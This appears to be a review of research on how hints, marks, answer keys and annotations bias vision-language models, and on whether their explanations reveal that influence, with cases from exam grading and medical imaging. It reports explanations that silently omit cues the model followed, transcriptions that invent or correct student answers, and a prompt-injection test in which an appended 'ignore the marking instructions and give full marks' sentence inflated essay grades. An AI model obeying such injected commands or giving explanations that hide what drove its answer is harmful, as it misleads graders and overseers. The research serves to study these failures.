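Balasubramanian and colleagues told their sorter which cue to look for, but in practice a reader usually won't know. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested how much knowing the cue matters. They used mathematics problems shown entirely in an image and added a misleading hint as text, such as a professor's supposed answer. They kept only problems that the model usually solved without the hint. A second model then read the explanations and either looked for the influence of a possible hint or, without being told of any hint, judged whether the answer came mainly from the text or from the image. Because the hint was the only relevant text, a judgment of "text" meant that the model had relied on the hint.

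When the explanations came from two models trained to reason at length, the second model could often detect the hint if it knew to look for one. But it had difficulty telling whether the answer came from the text or the image, because the long, fluent explanations made the wrong answer look like the result of reading the diagram. The result was reversed for two ordinary models, which named the hint less often but gave short explanations that visibly contradicted the picture. Scores on the text-or-image question were similar with GPT-5.4-mini as the reader, so a weak reader is probably not the main problem. The models whose explanations are most informative about a known cue may therefore be the hardest to check for cues the reader doesn't know about.

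The same experiments complicate the finding that explanations omit image cues more often. When Sánchez Villegas and colleagues printed the hints inside the image, most were about as influential and as easy to detect as they had been in the text. These images already contained printed text that the model had to read, which may explain the difference from hints on photographs. The result also suggests that whether an explanation omits a cue depends more on how subtle the cue is than on whether it is in the image. One subtle hint, a fake debugging message that gave away an answer, had too little effect on most models to analyse when it was in the text but clearly influenced them when it was in the image.

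An explanation can also misrepresent how much the ordinary contents of a picture matter. Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, used editing software to remove objects from about 3,400 photographs, creating about 5,300 test cases with one object missing in each. They measured the shift in the answer probabilities as half the sum of the absolute changes. If three options go from 70%, 20% and 10% to 40%, 50% and 10%, the shift is 0.3. They then calculated the correlation between this shift and whether the explanation mentioned the object. If explanations reflect what affects the answer, they should mention an object more often when removing it causes a larger shift.

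Across eight open VLMs, the correlation averaged 0.200 on one dataset and 0.129 on the other when the model reasoned before answering, and 0.303 and 0.264 when it answered first and explained afterwards. All four averages are weak. It is surprising that they were higher when the model explained afterwards, since reasoning written before the answer can influence it.

Part of that difference may be noise. As a control, the researchers had the software redraw 500 images without removing anything and tested one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on them. Redrawing alone produced a shift 57% as large as removing an object did when the model reasoned first, and 36% as large when it answered first. Such random shifts would weaken any correlation with what the explanation mentions.

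A simpler score in the same paper can make explanations look better than they are. It counts a failure only when the top answer changes and the explanation omits the object. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.919 on the second dataset when it reasoned first. But removing an object changed its answer in only 13.8% of the 500 control images, so it would still have scored 0.862 on those images if its explanations had never mentioned the object.

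### Does silence mean the explanation is unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that tests like Balasubramanian and colleagues' don't distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A model's answer depends on a vast number of internal calculations, and a few sentences have to leave most of them out. An explanation might omit the hint and still describe other steps that contributed to the answer. They tested this on text-only models with three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in metadata, and black squares beside the suggested option, which are the closest of the three to a mark on an image.

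For the three small models in the main test, at least 80% of the explanations did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. The researchers then replaced some of these explanations with an ellipsis. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one, so some explanations that omitted the hint still contributed to the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for the same question and estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, that chance reached almost 90% for one model at k = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two. They take the rise as a sign that single explanations are incomplete. But if each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. At that rate, an insurer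 who reads one explanation per claim would still miss the hint most of the time.

Extra attempts barely helped the small models mention the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava take this contrast as evidence that the rise for the professor's hint isn't just luck, since luck should help with every kind of hint. But luck would not help much if the chance of mentioning the squares was already close to zero. A larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, did mention them more often over repeated attempts, so sampling several explanations might be worth trying with newer systems.

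Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let P be the probability of the hinted answer, "old" the explanation the model writes without the hint, and "new" the one it writes with the hint but without mentioning it:

direct effect = P(question with hint, old) − P(question without hint, old)

indirect effect = P(question without hint, new) − P(question without hint, old)

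With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every task. The new explanation alone made the hinted answer more likely, even with the hint removed and never mentioned in the explanation. Such an explanation does more than justify a decision already made, and in that sense the criticism of the naming test is fair.

However, the black squares generally affected the answer more through the indirect route, by changing the model's reasoning, than through the direct one. This is a concern for anyone checking the model's work. If a tick on a claims form works the same way, the insurer will read a coherent case for approving the claim that doesn't mention the tick, even though the tick influenced the reasoning.

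## Wrong answers endorsed by a mark, by text or by both

A model can mention the tick on an insurer's form in its explanation and still copy it, so more frequent mentions would not show that the model copies the tick less. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested whether models that name misleading cues more often also follow them less. They asked the same questions with marks in the image, with written suggestions and with both, and recorded the models' answers and the cues mentioned in their explanations.

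### Marks and text, alone and together

Every cue was an endorsement. Helpful cues endorsed the right option and misleading cues endorsed a wrong one.

| Condition | Mark in the image | Written suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | None |
| Image cue | Helpful or misleading | None |
| Text cue | None | Helpful or misleading |
| Both, agreeing | Helpful | Helpful |
| | Misleading | Misleading |
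| Both, in conflict | Helpful | Misleading |
| | Misleading | Helpful |

The questions came from three tasks: the colours of polygons in synthetic pictures, recoloured photographs from COCO (a widely used image collection), and two-option questions about art style and visual similarity from BLINK (a benchmark of visual perception). In one polygon picture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly called an eight-sided shape purple, but it called the shape red when either a mark or a sentence endorsed red. Its explanation did not mention the cue in either case.

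This model got 50 of 100 polygon pictures right in the clean condition, 91 with a helpful mark and 4 with a misleading one, an accuracy gap of 87 points. When a sentence agreed with the mark, it got 96 right if both were helpful and 2 if both were misleading. At least 41 of the 91 pictures it got right with a helpful mark were ones it had got wrong without the mark, so testing it only on correctly marked pictures would make it look almost twice as accurate as it is without a mark.

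To compare cue following between conditions, the researchers kept only the items that a model answered correctly without cues and for which it gave a usable answer in both cued conditions. This excludes errors that the model makes without any cue, but each model has its own set of items, and the rates apply only to questions it can already answer.

A model can also resist a misleading cue and still answer wrongly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B resisted the misleading mark on 6 of the 50 polygon pictures that it had first got right. With the mark present, however, it gave only 4 right answers across all 100 pictures, so at least 2 of those 6 answers were another wrong colour.

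### Fewer silent failures, more wrong answers

A silent failure requires the model to follow the cue and the explanation to leave the cue out. Its rate is therefore a product:

silent-failure rate = cue-following rate × share of followed cues left unmentioned

The rate can fall because the model follows fewer cues or because its explanations mention more of the cues it follows. The main comparison, on those 50 polygon pictures, shows how different these two causes are. When both cues were present, the researchers counted an explanation as mentioning a cue if it mentioned either one.

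| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 50 pictures | Misleading mark | Misleading mark and text |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, cue named | 4 | 43 |
| Followed, no cue named (silent failure) | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted, cue named | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted, no cue named | 3 | 1 |

With the mark alone, the model gave the endorsed wrong answer on 44 of 50 pictures. In 40 of those cases its explanation didn't name a cue, so the silent-failure rate was 80% (40/50). With misleading text added, the model gave the endorsed wrong answer on 49 pictures, but only 6 were silent failures, a rate of 12% (6/50). The rate fell only because more explanations named a cue that the model then followed. A monitor that counted only silent failures would therefore show a large improvement, even though the model gave the endorsed wrong answer more often.

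The rise in cue following from 44 to 49 is less certain than the drop in silent failures. Its 95% interval runs from 2 to 18 percentage points, but includes zero once the researchers correct for all 24 comparisons of this kind in the study. They also chose this comparison as the main one after the fact. But even if cue following didn't rise, a large drop in silent failures without a matching drop in wrong answers is enough to argue against counting only silent failures.

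The explanations mostly named the text. Of the 49 given for answers that followed the cues, 35 named only the text, 3 only the mark, 5 both and 6 neither. The mark went unmentioned in 41, compared with 40 when it was the only cue, so the model silently followed the mark no less often. A reader who removed the misleading text because of these explanations would leave the mark in place, and the mark alone had misled the model on 44 pictures.

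The researchers did not ask the model which option had the mark, so in some cases it may have omitted the mark because it did not notice it. A sentence is easier to mention than a mark, and adding one also strengthens the suggestion. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of acknowledgment on an answer.

A language model sorted the explanations, as in the 2025 study of hints and thickened boxes, but this time people checked the results. Two annotators reviewed 100 responses and settled their disagreements. The model matched their final labels in 54 of 55 judgements about marks and all 58 about text. The annotators initially agreed on 86% of the judgements about marks, so it is not always obvious whether an explanation mentions a mark.

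### The same comparison in other models

Adding misleading text to a misleading mark increased cue following in all four open models, on polygons and photographs. The researchers did not run the open models on BLINK with both cues.

| Task | Model | Items | Cue following, mark → both | Silent failures, mark → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 → 49 | 40 → 6 |
| Polygons | Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 → 24 | 2 → 0 |
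| Polygons | InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 → 33 | 4 → 0 |
| Polygons | Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 → 16 | 7 → 11 |
| COCO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 19 → 57 | 19 → 49 or 50 |
| COCO | Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 2 |
| COCO | InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 12 → 27 | 12 → 14 |
| COCO | Gemma3-4B | 26 | 8 → 24 | 7 → 23 |

The added text made the models follow the cues more on both tasks, but silent failures fell for three of the four models on polygons and rose for all four on photographs. Tracking only silent failures would therefore make the added text look mostly helpful on polygons and harmful on photographs. The models are small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and the tasks are artificial, so the rates may be quite different for larger models and ordinary documents.

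An explanation that mentions a misleading cue can reveal little about whether the model followed it. On polygons with both misleading cues, all 48 of Qwen3.5-9B's explanations mentioned a cue, but the model followed the cues on 24 pictures and resisted them on the other 24.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also used odds ratios to compare acknowledgment and resistance within each condition. In the mark-only condition on polygons, when Qwen3.5-9B named the mark, it resisted the mark 26 times and followed it 6 times, or odds of about 4.3 to 1. When it didn't name the mark, it resisted 14 times and followed twice, or 7 to 1. The odds ratio is 4.3/7, or about 0.6, and a value below 1 means resistance was less common when the explanation named the cue.

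The combined odds ratio was below 1 in 11 of 12 conditions. This isn't strong evidence that models resist a cue less often when they name it, because leaving out a single model reversed the direction in six of the 12. InternVL3.5-8B was an exception on photographs, where it resisted all four marks it named and 25 of the 37 it didn't. The label "named" covers explanations that reject a cue as well as those that accept it, and separating the two might show a clearer relationship.

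In another test, the text credited the suggestion to an earlier annotator who might be wrong. This warning didn't make Qwen2.5-VL-7B follow the suggestion less often either. It followed the endorsement on 43 of 49 polygon pictures, the same number as in the comparison condition, but silent failures fell from 39 to 5.

### Three hosted models

The researchers also ran a few tests through the developers' paid interfaces, in which both the mark and the text were misleading. The table gives the number of items on which each model followed the cues, with silent failures in brackets.

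| Task | gpt-6-luna | claude-haiku-5-5 | gemini-3.5-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 19 of 22 (19) | 19 of 21 (4) | Not reported |
| COCO | 0 of 48 (0) | 2 of 49 (0) | Not reported |
| Polygons | 12 of 34 (6) | 15 of 36 (2) | 20 of 42 (0) |

Rahimiakbar and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models. The test procedures differed, the samples were small, and the product names did not identify fixed versions of the models.

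The GPT model followed the cues on 19 of 22 BLINK items but never on the photographs, so a test on photographs alone would have missed the problem. BLINK items have only two options, so every wrong answer counts as cue following, but a model that guessed would choose the endorsed answer only about half the time. Perhaps the photographs gave clearer evidence than BLINK's questions about style and similarity.

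The photographs also show that a model can resist a cue without mentioning it. Both models almost always resisted the cues, but the GPT model named one in 4 of its 48 explanations and the Claude model in 40 of 49.

### Asking for evidence first

One possible remedy is to ask the model to describe the visual evidence and mention any cues. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested this on items that the model could answer correctly without cues under both the ordinary and new prompts. On 40 polygon pictures where a mark and text both endorsed a wrong answer, the new prompt reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's silent failures from 6 to 0, but the model still followed the cues on 39 pictures, as it had under the ordinary prompt.

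On a set of 65 photographs, the request made the results worse. Cue following rose from 54 to 62, and the number of explanations that named a cue fell from 9 or 10 (the sorter could not classify one) to 2. Across 12 combinations of model and task, cue following rose in seven, stayed the same in two and fell in three. Silent failures rose in five, stayed the same in three and fell in four, so the request alone is not a dependable safeguard.

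A possible reason is that the model has already settled on an answer when it starts to describe the evidence. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tracked the answer probabilities of 18 VLMs while they reasoned. The models often favoured their final answer before the reasoning began or within its first few steps, and later steps tended to reinforce it. A model that already leans towards "red" may describe a purple polygon as red. However, the new prompt combined the requests for evidence and acknowledgment, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

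The researchers also tested how much an explanation's reasoning contributes to the answer. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 COCO photographs with misleading marks and text, supplied different text for it to continue from, and had it choose an option.

| Text supplied before the choice | Right answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The explanation it wrote with the cues | 3 |
| The explanation it wrote without the cues | 30 |
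| Only the answer it gave without the cues | 38 |
| The explanation it wrote without the cues, minus the answer | 1 |

Supplying only the answer worked better than supplying the full explanation. The model chose the supplied answer all 50 times, including the 12 times that answer was wrong, so it had only switched from following one endorsement to following another. This makes it harder to interpret experiments such as Zaman and Srivastava's, which alter an explanation and check whether the answer changes. A change shows that the explanation matters, but perhaps only because it contains an answer. These results don't show that reasoning is useless, because the edited explanations contained mostly generic strategies and little description of the picture.

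When Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed a mark to a wrong answer, that answer was partly present in its internal state just before it gave its final answer, whether or not its explanation mentioned the mark. The researchers tested this by copying that state into a separate prompt that contained no picture. For 13 polygon pictures on which the model had silently followed the mark, the probability of the wrong option was 20.7% with the state copied from the clean version and 46.5% with the state from the marked version. For four on which it had named the mark, the probability rose from 9.0% to 73.5%. These results don't show that the model recognised the mark as an influence.

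### When the text contradicts the picture

Rahimiakbar and colleagues give no rates in their main text for the conditions in which the mark and the written suggestion conflict. Other researchers have measured a related conflict, in which a text contradicts the picture itself. In these studies, the text is evidence, such as a description or an equation, rather than an endorsement of an answer, and "following the image" means relying on the scene. When a mark and a written suggestion conflict, "following the image" could instead mean copying a misleading mark.

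Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten models a picture, a question and a text that supported the right answer, supported a wrong one or was irrelevant. A sentence before the text warned that it might contain errors. They first recorded the model's answer from the text alone and from the picture alone. Where these differed, they calculated

text preference ratio = answers matching the text ÷ (answers matching the text + answers matching the picture)

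When the text supported a wrong answer about an everyday photograph, the ratio was 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 83% for Claude Haiku, 27% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude Sonnet. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy fell from 79% to 29%, while Claude Sonnet's hardly changed. Deng and colleagues call the overall pattern "blind faith in text", which describes LLaVA-NeXT-7B much better than Claude Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all four.

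The ratio can also understate the damage because it leaves out answers that match neither source. Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio of only 29%, but its accuracy fell from 86% to 51%. Some of its errors were probably answers it would not have given from the text alone or the picture alone.

Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average ratio only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Further training on 1,000 examples worked much better. It raised the model's accuracy with misleading text from 51% to 83%, but lowered its accuracy with correct text from 93% to 87%.

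Deng and colleagues suggest that models favour text because they learn from much more of it. In their upper limit on the error of a model trained on N text-only examples and M examples with images, one term is multiplied by M/(N + M) for text and by N/(N + M) for images with text. With 95 text-only examples for every 5 with images, these factors are 5% and 95%. But an upper limit on error doesn't determine which source a model will follow, so the explanation is plausible but not confirmed.

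Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) found in *Mixed Signals* that whether a model favors the picture or the text depends on the task. They altered equations, descriptions and other texts to contradict the accompanying pictures, and counted only items that the model had answered correctly when picture and text agreed. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that followed the picture minus the percentage that followed the text. It ranged from −74.4 for Qwen2-VL-72B on descriptions of where objects were to +56.8 for GPT-4o mini on the roots of polynomials.

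Models generally followed the text on easy items and moved towards the picture on harder ones. For example, they used the equation to find the root of a straight line but increasingly used the plot for polynomials of higher degree. For networks with at least 32 connections, reliance on the picture was nearly 100%, according to Megagon Labs' *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?*, a summary by the same researchers. They think that models favour whichever source is easier to use. GPT-4o's results support this only in part:

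| Task | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy, picture only | Bias (+ picture, − text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two points in a network connected? | 92.9 | 96.0 | +52.3 |
| Is a function convex? | 94.1 | 92.5 | −65.2 |
| Roots of a polynomial | 34.7 | 98.8 | +42.3 |
| Physics and chemistry | 92.9 | 84.8 | +19.1 |
| Where objects are | 98.8 | 67.7 | +6.9 |

GPT-4o judged convexity about equally well from the formula or the plot, yet it strongly favoured the formula. It was much better at locating objects from the text, yet it slightly favoured the picture. The polynomial result fits the explanation, but the plots marked the answers by highlighting the roots in red. This may be part of the reason GPT-4o did so well with them.

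Pezeshkpour and colleagues also asked models to report when the text and picture disagreed, using sets in which half of the pairs were mismatched. GPT-4o was right 87.3% of the time on convexity when the prompt simply asked it to report a mismatch. Qwen2-VL-72B was barely better than guessing on the three mathematical tasks, never exceeding 55% with any of three methods.

A newer study offers a way to reconcile these findings. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separate the strength of the evidence from the weight that a model gives to each source. Their formula is

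s = w₁t + w₂v + p

Here s is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the text's answer rather than the picture's, t is the evidence from the text, v is the evidence from the picture (negative if it supports the picture's answer), and p is the model's preference from the question alone. The weights on text and picture are w₁ and w₂. Suppose t = 3, v = −1.5, p = 0, w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 1. Then s = 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, so the model has a 57% chance of giving the text's answer even though it gives more weight to pictures.

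They tested this on four small open models by blurring the pictures and replacing words in the texts. They set the formula's weights using items with at most one damaged source, then predicted the results when both were damaged. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation for three models and 69% for Gemma3-4B. A rule in which the model follows only the source that makes it more confident did much worse, so the models seem to combine the two sources.

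Qwen3.5-4B gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight it gave pictures. But the text evidence was 1.44 times as strong as the picture evidence for scanned documents, 2.03 times for everyday photographs and 2.88 times for street and other real-world scenes. Multiplying strength by weight gives ratios of 0.95, 1.14 and 1.94, where a ratio above 1 favours the text. This fits the model's behaviour, since it leaned towards the picture on documents and towards the text on real-world scenes. A model can therefore seem to trust text blindly because the text evidence is stronger. The tests partly built in this advantage, because the passages stated an answer outright while the model had to work out the answer from the picture.

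Barua and colleagues did not test endorsements, but a similar sum would explain why models followed the cue more often in all eight comparisons when misleading text was added to a misleading mark. It would also mean that a tick on a claims form influences a model most when the photographs are unclear, which is when an insurer most needs an independent opinion.

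## Handwritten exams read with the answer key supplied

Developers sometimes deliberately give a model a cue to make its output more accurate. In *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading*, Grabowski (2026) gave five VLMs the answer key while they read students' handwritten answers. The key was in the prompt, not the image, but the study is a useful comparison with visual cues such as ticks and highlights because Grabowski ran every model with and without the key and counted both the errors it removed and the errors it caused.

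The students solved problems on paper and wrote each answer as a single capital letter in a printed table. The 61 exams, from Offenburg University in Germany, contain 3,141 such letters on 742 scanned pages. Some students wrote a letter above or below its cell, used cursive, or crossed one letter out and put another beside it. YOLOv5, an older program that detects and classifies letters, read only 90.9% of the letters correctly.

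The model must report the letter the student wrote, even if the answer is wrong. Other software then compares that letter with the key and awards the points. In the version with the hint, the prompt also lists the expected letters for the page.

The answer key is evidence about what a student wrote. If a handwritten letter could be an E or an F and the key lists F, F is the better guess, because most answers are right. The published error rates imply that about 2,394 of the 3,141 answers were right and 747 were wrong. But for those 747 answers, the key gives a letter that the student did not write, and grading has to identify those answers.

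### Lost points and unearned points

A false negative is a right answer marked wrong, and a false positive is a wrong answer marked right. The table shows each count first without the hint and then with it.

| Model | False negatives | False positives | Total marking errors | Letters read correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 52 → 14 | 1 → 11 | 53 → 25 | 97.6 → 98.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48 → 12 | 1 → 16 | 49 → 28 | 97.8 → 98.2 |
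| Qwen3-VL-30B | 137 → 37 | 4 → 32 | 141 → 69 | 93.9 → 96.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 144 → 27 | 5 → 80 | 149 → 107 | 93.6 → 95.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 239 → 39 | 1 → 193 | 240 → 232 | 89.6 → 90.1 |

In every model, the hint cut false negatives by 73% to 84% but raised false positives. This looks worthwhile for the two Gemini models. Grok had 200 fewer false negatives but 192 more false positives, so its total errors fell by only 8 and its accuracy rose by half a percentage point.

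With the hint, Grok accepted 193 of the 747 wrong answers, or about a quarter, compared with 1 without it, yet its accuracy barely changed. Overall accuracy hides dependence on a cue whenever the cue fixes about as many errors as it causes.

Most of those 193 letters were probably legible. Without the hint, Grok misread about 327 letters, of which 239 were right answers and about 88 were wrong answers. So if both counts cover the same letters, Grok read at least 105 of the 193 correctly before the hint changed its reading.

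The near-balance in Grok's errors also depends on how well the students did. If p is the share of right answers, then

total error rate = p × false-negative rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

The hint lowered Grok's false-negative rate from 10.0% to 1.6% and raised its false-positive rate from 0.1% to 25.8%. With 76% of answers right, as in these exams, the two changes almost cancel out in the total error rate. If the same rates held on a harder exam with 50% of answers right, the hint would raise the total error rate from 5.1% to 13.7%. On an easy exam with 95% right, it would lower the rate from 9.5% to 2.8%. Whether the hint appears to help or harm grading could therefore depend on how many answers the class gets right.

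Models that were worse at reading the letters generally accepted more wrong answers when they had the hint. This fits Barua and colleagues' formula, since handwriting is weaker evidence for a model that reads it badly. But reading skill doesn't explain all of the difference between models. Qwen3-VL-30B and GPT-5.2 made about the same number of errors without the hint, yet with it GPT-5.2 accepted 80 wrong answers and Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 32.

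### The case for grading without a marker

Grabowski argues that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the hint is good enough to run unattended. He considers false negatives harmful and false positives lenient at worst. He applied one grading table to all 61 exams and compared the grades with those from human marking. With the hint, 54 grades stayed the same, 3 got worse and 4 got better. Without it, 12 got worse and none got better. The system would e-mail each student the result, and Grabowski expects the three students with worse grades to complain and have their exams reviewed.

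The hint protects students who wrote the right letter. But the e-mail asks students to reply only if their grade would get worse, and they have no reason to report an error in their favour anyway, so the four raised grades would stand. At the same rates, a course with 300 students would have about 15 lowered grades and 20 raised ones, and the university would hear about the lowered ones at most. Raised grades harm other students when they compete for places or scholarships, and a student whose mistake goes unmarked doesn't learn of it.

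Grabowski leaves a field trial to future work, so it is also unknown how many students would notice a misread letter. He considers comparing the readings with and without the hint but judges this unnecessary. However, *Hybrid E-Assessment in Higher Education* (Grabowski and Canz, 2026) describes a version in which an examiner reviews pages where two model configurations disagree.

The evidence comes from one author, Grabowski, at one institution. He picked the best of ten combinations of model and prompt, and estimated its errors on the same exams he had used to pick it. Three lowered grades in 61 exams are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%. Grabowski describes the exams in one place as 61 of 100 from a single exam and in another as coming from different courses, so it is unclear how varied they are.

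The European Union's AI Act may also be a legal obstacle, because it classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) take this to rule out fully automated grading of high-stakes exams without meaningful human control. A review that starts only when a student complains might not count as such control.

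### When the answer is longer than a letter

Grabowski could leave the key out because his models only had to read. A model that grades a proof or a program usually gets a reference solution, and its marks can be less accurate without one. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had language models grade 570 students' code, supplied as text. A Gemini Flash-Lite model's marks out of 35 were on average 1.78 points too low with the reference solution and 3.30 points too high without it.

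Qwen2.5-Coder-32B marked the same exam far too harshly when it had the solution, and more accurately without it. The researchers suspect that it had relied too heavily on the solution. On a second exam, removing the solution hardly affected its accuracy. So the same model may need the key for one exam and do better without it on another, and its errors can lower a student's mark as well as raise it.

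Models sometimes fix students' mistakes when transcribing, even without an answer key. In an example from *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), a student had written 3 + 2 = 6. GPT-4.1-mini transcribed the page three times and silently corrected the mistake on the third. Telling the model not to correct errors stopped this in the example, but a similar instruction only partly worked in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), where two small Qwen models transcribed text with deliberate errors. The instruction reduced the extra mistakes that those errors caused by roughly 30% to 50%, but slightly increased mistakes on normal text.

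The model sometimes transcribes an answer that the student didn't write. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026) describes transcriptions containing text that was absent from the page. This text was sometimes similar to the reference solution, which raised the student's score. *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports adding a separate check for whether an answer exists, after a model in rare cases invented content for a blank space. These cases don't establish how often the reference solution causes such inventions. But because a fluent transcription of the right answer gives no sign that the student never wrote it, a grader's transcription needs checking against the page.

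### Marks that change between runs

Two marks can differ for reasons other than a cue. Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, had three open VLMs grade the same handwritten answers five times each. The models gave a separate mark for each criterion in the marking scheme, such as a correct definition or a suitable example. The researchers had already trained the models on one examiner's marks and kept the prompt and scans the same in every run. A model's runs could differ only in how it randomly picked each token.

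Marks differed across five runs on 50.2% of the 291 criteria for InternVL3-8B, 58.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 63.6% for Pixtral-12B. A standard measure of reliability, where 1 means perfect agreement between runs, was still fairly high at 0.790 to 0.874, because marks vary much more between answers than between runs. A student whose answer is marked in only one run could still have received a different mark in another.

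The changes were usually modest. The standard deviation for a criterion averaged about 0.25 to 0.32 marks, on criteria worth between 0.5 and 4 marks. Human marking varied too, with two faculty members who independently graded the same criteria giving exactly the same mark only 19.6% of the time.

Tonmoy and colleagues recommend greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This removes random variation, but if the mark is wrong, the model would repeat the same error every time.

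A larger model may also be more consistent. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, had Claude Opus 4.6 grade 15 handwritten papers twice, a week apart, and found a reliability of 0.96. On a separate set of 20 papers, however, its marks were too high by an average of 0.68 out of 20. It also had trouble identifying a student's final multiple-choice answer after a correction.

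Grabowski reports only one result for each model with the hint and one without. Grok's jump from 1 false positive to 193 is far too large to be chance, but the difference between the two Gemini models, 11 and 16, could easily be chance.

### Instructions inserted into essays

An answer key is meant to help the grader, but a student could add text to manipulate the grader. Karjus and colleagues tested this form of prompt injection on 100 randomly chosen essays by Estonian ninth-graders. They had GPT-4.1 grade each essay with and without a one-sentence command added at the end to ignore the marking instructions and give full marks. The model scored nine aspects of each essay separately, for a maximum total of 27 points.

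The added sentence raised the total by 6.43 points on average. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. The average gain is nearly a quarter of the whole scale, although Karjus and colleagues describe most of the gains as small. GPT-4.1 normally gave about 18 points across all the ninth-grade essays, about 9 below the maximum. If the 100 essays were typical, the sentence added roughly 70% of the points still available.

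This was a small test of one model, which newer ones have since replaced, and the grading prompt had no protection against such instructions. The researchers suggest telling the model to treat any commands in an essay as part of the essay, and they think a human reviewer would probably catch the sentence, but they tested neither remedy. The essays were also typed. On a scanned exam, the model would first have to read the handwritten instruction correctly, so this test doesn't show how large the effect would be there.

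### Scripts that already carry a marker's ticks

The closest exam equivalent of the insurer's form would be a script that a VLM grades with an earlier marker's ticks and scores still visible. No published study seems to have measured how those marks affect the VLM's grade. Researchers have had such scripts but removed the marks first, which is sensible if they want an independent grade.

Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, scanned 349 exams that teaching assistants had already graded. The assistants had marked in red, pink and green, which students were not allowed to use, so image-editing software could remove the marks before the pages went to GPT-5. Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, also erased visible human scores and comments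 from their scans before GPT-5.5 graded them. Neither team had its model grade the unerased pages as well, a comparison that would have shown how much the first marker influenced the model.

The nearest experiment, in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), uses only text. A language model grades an answer from 0 to 5, either with no history or after seeing a score supposedly given by an earlier judge. That score is a random number below 4, so it contains no information about the answer. The researchers conclude that such scores compromise the model's independence. But the version with the score also describes the answer as a revision and gives an attempt number, so the comparison can't show how much of the effect comes from the score itself.

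## Arrows, calipers and circles on clinical images

The researchers who wanted an independent grade could erase the first marker's red ink from an exam script. Marks on clinical images are harder to remove because many of them serve a purpose. A radiologist draws an arrow so that the surgeon looks at the right shadow, a sonographer places calipers (pairs of small crosses) to measure a cyst, and a tube in the chest is part of the patient's treatment. Unlike text an attacker might add to a scan, these marks aren't meant to mislead, but they can still give away an answer.

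An arrow on a scan, like the circle around a scratch in the insurer's photographs, shows where to look and that somebody thought there was something to see. A model can use the arrow to find the lesion and then judge it, or it can skip that judgment and rely on the suspicion of whoever drew the arrow.

### Surgical ink and chest drains

The best-known cases are older than today's VLMs and involved single-purpose image classifiers, which give a score for a disease but can't take a question or write an explanation.

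In a 2019 study in *JAMA Dermatology*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested a commercial melanoma classifier on 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink from a surgical skin marker. The classifier correctly identified 84.1% of the benign moles without ink but only 45.8% with it, so false alarms rose from about 17 to 58. It identified all 23 melanomas with ink and 22 without, so a test on melanomas alone would have made the ink look slightly helpful. Dermatologists tend to mark the moles they find suspicious, so the classifier had probably learned to associate ink with melanoma.

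*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a classifier that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall, and many of the positive X-rays showed one. The chance that the classifier ranked an X-ray with a collapsed lung above one without was 0.94 when the patient with the collapsed lung had a drain and 0.77 when that patient did not. Guessing would give 0.5. The overall figure of 0.87 hid the weaker result for untreated patients, whom an alert could help most.

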